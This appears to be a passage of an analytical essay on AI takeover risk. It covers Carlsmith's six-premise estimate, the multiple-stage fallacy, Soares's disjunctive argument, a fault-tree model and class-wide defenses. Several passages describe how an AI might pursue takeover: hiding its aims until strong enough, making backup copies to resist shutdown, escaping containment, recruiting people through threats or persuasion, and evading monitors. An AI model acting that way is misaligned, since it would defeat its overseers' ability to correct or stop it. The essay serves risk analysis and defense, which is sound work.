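Arguments about motive cover the most routes, because an AI that doesn't want power won't use any of them, however easy. The main reason to expect an AI to want power is that power helps with almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals might all seek it. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger imagines picking a plan at random from all those that would achieve something extremely hard, such as building a fast, working copy of a human brain in software. He thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, since most plans for hard tasks work better if they also gather resources and remove threats.

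Developers do not pick plans at random, so his argument also depends on the claim that current training produces AIs whose plans are more like random ones than like a person's. A skeptic can dispute this without discussing weapons or hacking. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AIs would tend to seek power, but the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the proofs don't establish what the case for existential risk needs. That removes one reason to expect AIs to seek power, but it isn't evidence that they won't.

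An argument that AIs won't want to take over also has to hold for every sufficiently capable AI. If 100 unrelated systems each had a 1% chance of wanting to take over, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Sotala's gradual handover could happen even if no AI wanted control, because people could keep giving some away for convenience.

Every AI takeover requires access of some kind, so completely isolating AIs would be an excellent barrier. Hardly any company would do this, because access makes AIs useful. Partial limits are more realistic, but they block only the routes that depend on the restricted access.

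The need for concealment is a weaker general barrier, because an AI has to hide only while people can still stop it. For example, an AI might have made so many backup copies that removing them all would mean shutting down the internet. People who knew what it was doing might then decide not to stop it.

An AI's need to carry on without human help is mainly an obstacle to human extinction, though it also makes some takeover plans harder. The world's infrastructure is suited to human bodies, so an AI that couldn't get people to work for it would have to rebuild much of that infrastructure.

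### Carlsmith's chain

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to set out everything an AI catastrophe requires. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, and announced that he was moving to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

The report concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans. And they understand reasonably well how gaining power would affect those plans. Carlsmith gives six premises about such systems, each with a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true:

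| What has to be true by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building these systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
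| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5% and added a point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He never claimed much precision. Using low and high guesses for each premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

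The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%, according to the Alignment Newsletter. That is close to Carlsmith's estimate, but Carlsmith warns that most of the people he talks to about this already worry about it.

None of the premises is about a specific route. Hacking, pathogens and persuasion matter mainly to the fifth premise, that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of power. If rebutting one route lowered the probability of that premise from 40% to 35%, the overall probability would fall from 5.1% to 4.5%. An argument that halved the probability of the third premise, about how hard safe systems are to build, would halve the overall probability to 2.6%, whichever route the AI might have taken.

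The first two premises differ from the others because they are partly about timing. Someone who expects companies to build these systems soon could set both at 100%, which would nearly double the result to 9.9%. Doubting that the technology will arrive by 2070 is therefore little reason to worry less about what happens when it does.

Carlsmith goes no higher than 40% on the fifth premise because people respond to disasters. If AIs stole money or seized infrastructure, governments might recall products, pass laws or ban some systems. He points out that accidents led countries such as the United States to build less nuclear power, and that people have largely avoided human cloning. This argument applies to many routes, but only if the early failures are visible and small enough to survive. Such responses would offer less protection if AI improved very quickly or if a system behaved well until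 it was strong enough to take over.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls a common mistake with arguments like this the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a tiny number. The multiplication itself is correct, provided each probability takes the earlier stages as given:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

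The mistake comes from the numbers people put in, because it is hard to imagine how much their views should change after several surprising things have happened. Suppose someone thinks two pictures of AI development are equally likely. In the dangerous picture, each of six stages has a 90% chance of happening, and in the safe one, each has a 30% chance. Within either picture, the stages are independent. Each stage then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying the six chances gives 4.7%.

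The correct answer is 26.6%. Each stage that happens makes the dangerous picture more likely, so the person should raise the probability of the second stage to 75% once the first has happened, and of the third to 84% once the second has happened too, rather than use 60% throughout.

Carlsmith discusses this problem in his report and adds that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a lower result. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak because he chose the numbers to be consistent with his earlier estimate and was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises.

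A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the six premises were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith therefore calls his figure a lower bound on the probability of catastrophes of this kind. But he would be much less worried if he learned that one of the premises was false, so he evidently thinks such cases are unlikely.

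### Soares turns the chain around

Soares argues the reverse in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), which he posted as So8res. People kept telling him that he seemed to expect humanity to reach catastrophe by some narrow path. He thinks survival is the outcome that requires a narrow path, and he put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, counting only ruin caused by AIs with the wrong goals, not by people misusing AI.

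His list of what has to go right has about 15 main items in three groups. Conditions in the world have to allow a good outcome, which includes a workable plan that a leading AI developer accepts and enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of giving AIs safe goals, and notice every fatal difficulty early enough to deal with it. And the first organization to build powerful AI has to care about safety, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and avoid leaking its technology.

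If 15 things each had an independent 90% chance of going right, the chance that all of them did would be only 21%. Soares, who had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, himself raises the objection that multiplying the chances of success could be its mirror image, the "dual fallacy".

This mistake makes disaster look far too unlikely or far too likely, depending on what the stages describe. If the six stages in the earlier example are things humanity must get right, and the two pictures are a competent and an incompetent humanity, then multiplying six 60% chances together puts survival at 4.7% and disaster at 95%. The correct figures are 26.6% and 73%.

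Soares accepts that the problems on his list are correlated, and that solving one is evidence that people can solve the rest. He concludes that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. Strictly, this holds only if a competent humanity would solve all of them. He also grants that success on some problems can make up for failure on others. For example, a good enough technical solution might compensate for a badly run organization.

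His pessimism therefore rests mostly on one judgment, that people aren't competent enough and won't become so in time. His main example is the US government's early response to COVID-19, which he says included banning private tests and taking protective equipment that states had bought. This is fair evidence that a warning doesn't guarantee a sensible reaction, but it is only one episode, and effective vaccines were available within a year. Carlsmith's examples of restraint, such as cloning, give some reason for optimism. There are too few examples on either side to support a confident estimate.

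Carlsmith's and Soares's arguments can each be rewritten in the other's form, because if survival needs A and B and C, then disaster follows from the failure of any one of them. Calling a risk "disjunctive" or "conjunctive" is therefore not evidence about its size. An estimate of its size depends on the probabilities and on whether the list of conditions includes everything that matters.

titotal replied to the post that it left out an important premise. Soares took it for granted that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, and did not even list this as something that might fail to happen. Bensinger answered that human intelligence is a low bar. He gave the example of the board game Go, where only about a year passed between an AI's first win against a professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI.

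Go shows how narrow the range of human ability can be on a single task. But it has the same weakness as the chess analogy, because both players start with equal resources and the AI can practice without limit. The premise titotal identifies as missing is the one that piecemeal rebuttals address, so Soares's list can't show that those rebuttals are irrelevant.

### Where the gates go

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, puts both forms of argument in one fault tree. At the top are six conditions joined by AND, so removing any one of them prevents the catastrophe:

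- It is possible for an AI to improve itself into a superintelligence.
- Somebody builds a "seed AI" that can start doing so.
- Containment fails.
- People's attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Lower in the tree, many branches are joined by OR. It lists seven ways to build a seed AI, three of which are placeholders labeled "other". A proof that nobody could copy a human brain into a computer would rule out one and leave six.

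Barrett and Baum also mark where safety measures would act. Review boards that judge how risky research is affect all seven ways of building a seed AI, including the placeholders. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow to each because the effect may differ. A board might easily control a large project that imitates the brain but have little influence over an intelligence that emerged from a network of existing systems, and it might never hear of a secret project.

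A measure that applies to every branch can therefore fail to reduce the risk from one of them. Suppose each of the seven has an independent 10% chance of producing a seed AI, so the chance that at least one does is 52%. A board that removes nine-tenths of the risk from six branches and none from the seventh lowers that chance to 15%. It can't fall below 10%, however strict the board becomes about the six.

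"And" and "or" gates are easy to confuse. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail "or" if containment of the finished superintelligence fails. They then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent "and" escaping containment. They seem to mean "and", since an AI that never became superintelligent would lack the ability to escape. If each safeguard had an independent 50% chance of failing, an "and" gate would give a 25% chance of disaster and an "or" gate would give 75%.

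Engineers use fault trees to find minimal cut sets, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes as the critical pathways to failure. Each is a combination of events that is enough to cause the disaster, but would not be if any event were removed. Schneier's burglary has ten, because the thief can enter the house by the door or the window and get into the safe in any of five ways. Getting into the house is a shared prerequisite, but no single event appears in all ten sets. To stop every burglary, the owner has to block both the door and the window, or all five ways into the safe.

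The six conditions are also required only for the kind of catastrophe that Barrett and Baum model, in which an AI improves itself until it can dominate the world. Karnofsky's scenario of hundreds of millions of human-level AIs does not require such self-improvement, and neither does a gradual handover. Proving that self-improvement is impossible would therefore rule out the catastrophe in this model but only part of the overall risk.

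### Removing a whole class of flaw

Computer security offers an example of a defense that works on a whole class of attacks. Many security flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. In older programming languages such as C, programmers have to prevent these errors themselves, and even the best programmers miss some. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of them automatically, either by rejecting a program that might contain one before it runs or by stopping the program when one occurs. Nobody has to find the individual flaws, so the defense also covers flaws that nobody has listed.

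The protection covers only the code that programmers write or rewrite in such a language, and a huge amount of older code remains in use. Some of these languages also let programmers turn off the checks where they need to, and a mistake there can bring the old problem back.

Attackers would also have other classes of flaw to use. Google counted 90 zero-days for 2025, and about 35% of them were memory errors. Without those, nearly 60 would have been left, and some attackers who lost a memory error would have looked for something else. A general defense against one class of flaw still leaves the other classes open, but it stops far more than fixing a single flaw does, and defenders don't have to repeat it every month.

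Bensinger writes that in the history of computer security, robust software has almost always lagged "far, far behind" less robust versions of the same software. Memory errors fit this pattern quite well. Java, which prevents most of them, was available in the 1990s, but attackers were still exploiting memory errors in 2025. Developers delay partly because rewriting working software is expensive and customers rarely notice the difference. An AI developer could have the same reason to postpone a safety measure that slowed it down.

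### What a general rebuttal and a general defense need

To cover unlisted routes, a skeptic has to show that a requirement follows from what a takeover is. Surveying the known routes isn't enough, because an unlisted one might not share what they have in common. For example, every takeover requires some kind of access, because an AI can't take control without affecting the world. But a takeover doesn't have to involve a laboratory, even if many of the scenarios people discuss include one.

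The skeptic then has to show that AIs would have no way to meet the requirement. Carlsmith lists four ways an AI might get people to work for it: payment, promises, persuasion and threats. The finding that persuasion fades within months applies to only one of these.

These two tasks are hard to do together. "The AI must affect the world" is necessary, but nobody could show that an AI would fail to do it. "The AI must secretly recruit skilled biologists" would be much harder to achieve, but many takeovers don't need it. A good general rebuttal needs a requirement between these two, and "the AI must get large numbers of people to do physical work, knowingly or not" may be the best candidate for the near future. It would stop being a requirement if robots could do the work.

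An incomplete defense can still be useful. Suppose a takeover needs motive, access and concealment, and an AI has an independent 50% chance of each, so a 12.5% chance of all three. Defenses that cut each chance to 25% would lower the chance of all three to 1.6%, and any route that needs all three, listed or not, would have at most that chance of working. But an AI that understood its developers' systems better than they did might defeat all the defenses at once, which would put the chance back at 12.5%.

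*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* distinguishes measures aimed at one pathway from measures aimed at a general feature of a risk. For risks in which the AI itself is the actor, the paper's general measures include monitoring AI agents and developing AIs that are not agents. Neither requires guessing the route, but monitoring has to work on an AI that may be trying to evade it.

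An AI that wants power will look for ways around limits on its access and around anyone watching it, so closing one gap may only lead it to another. Ensuring that the AI doesn't want power would prevent this substitution altogether, since it would have no reason to look for another route. But this is also the hardest defense to confirm, because an AI that did want power might behave well for years until it was safe to stop. A developer that believes its AI has no such motive still needs the other defenses in case it is wrong.
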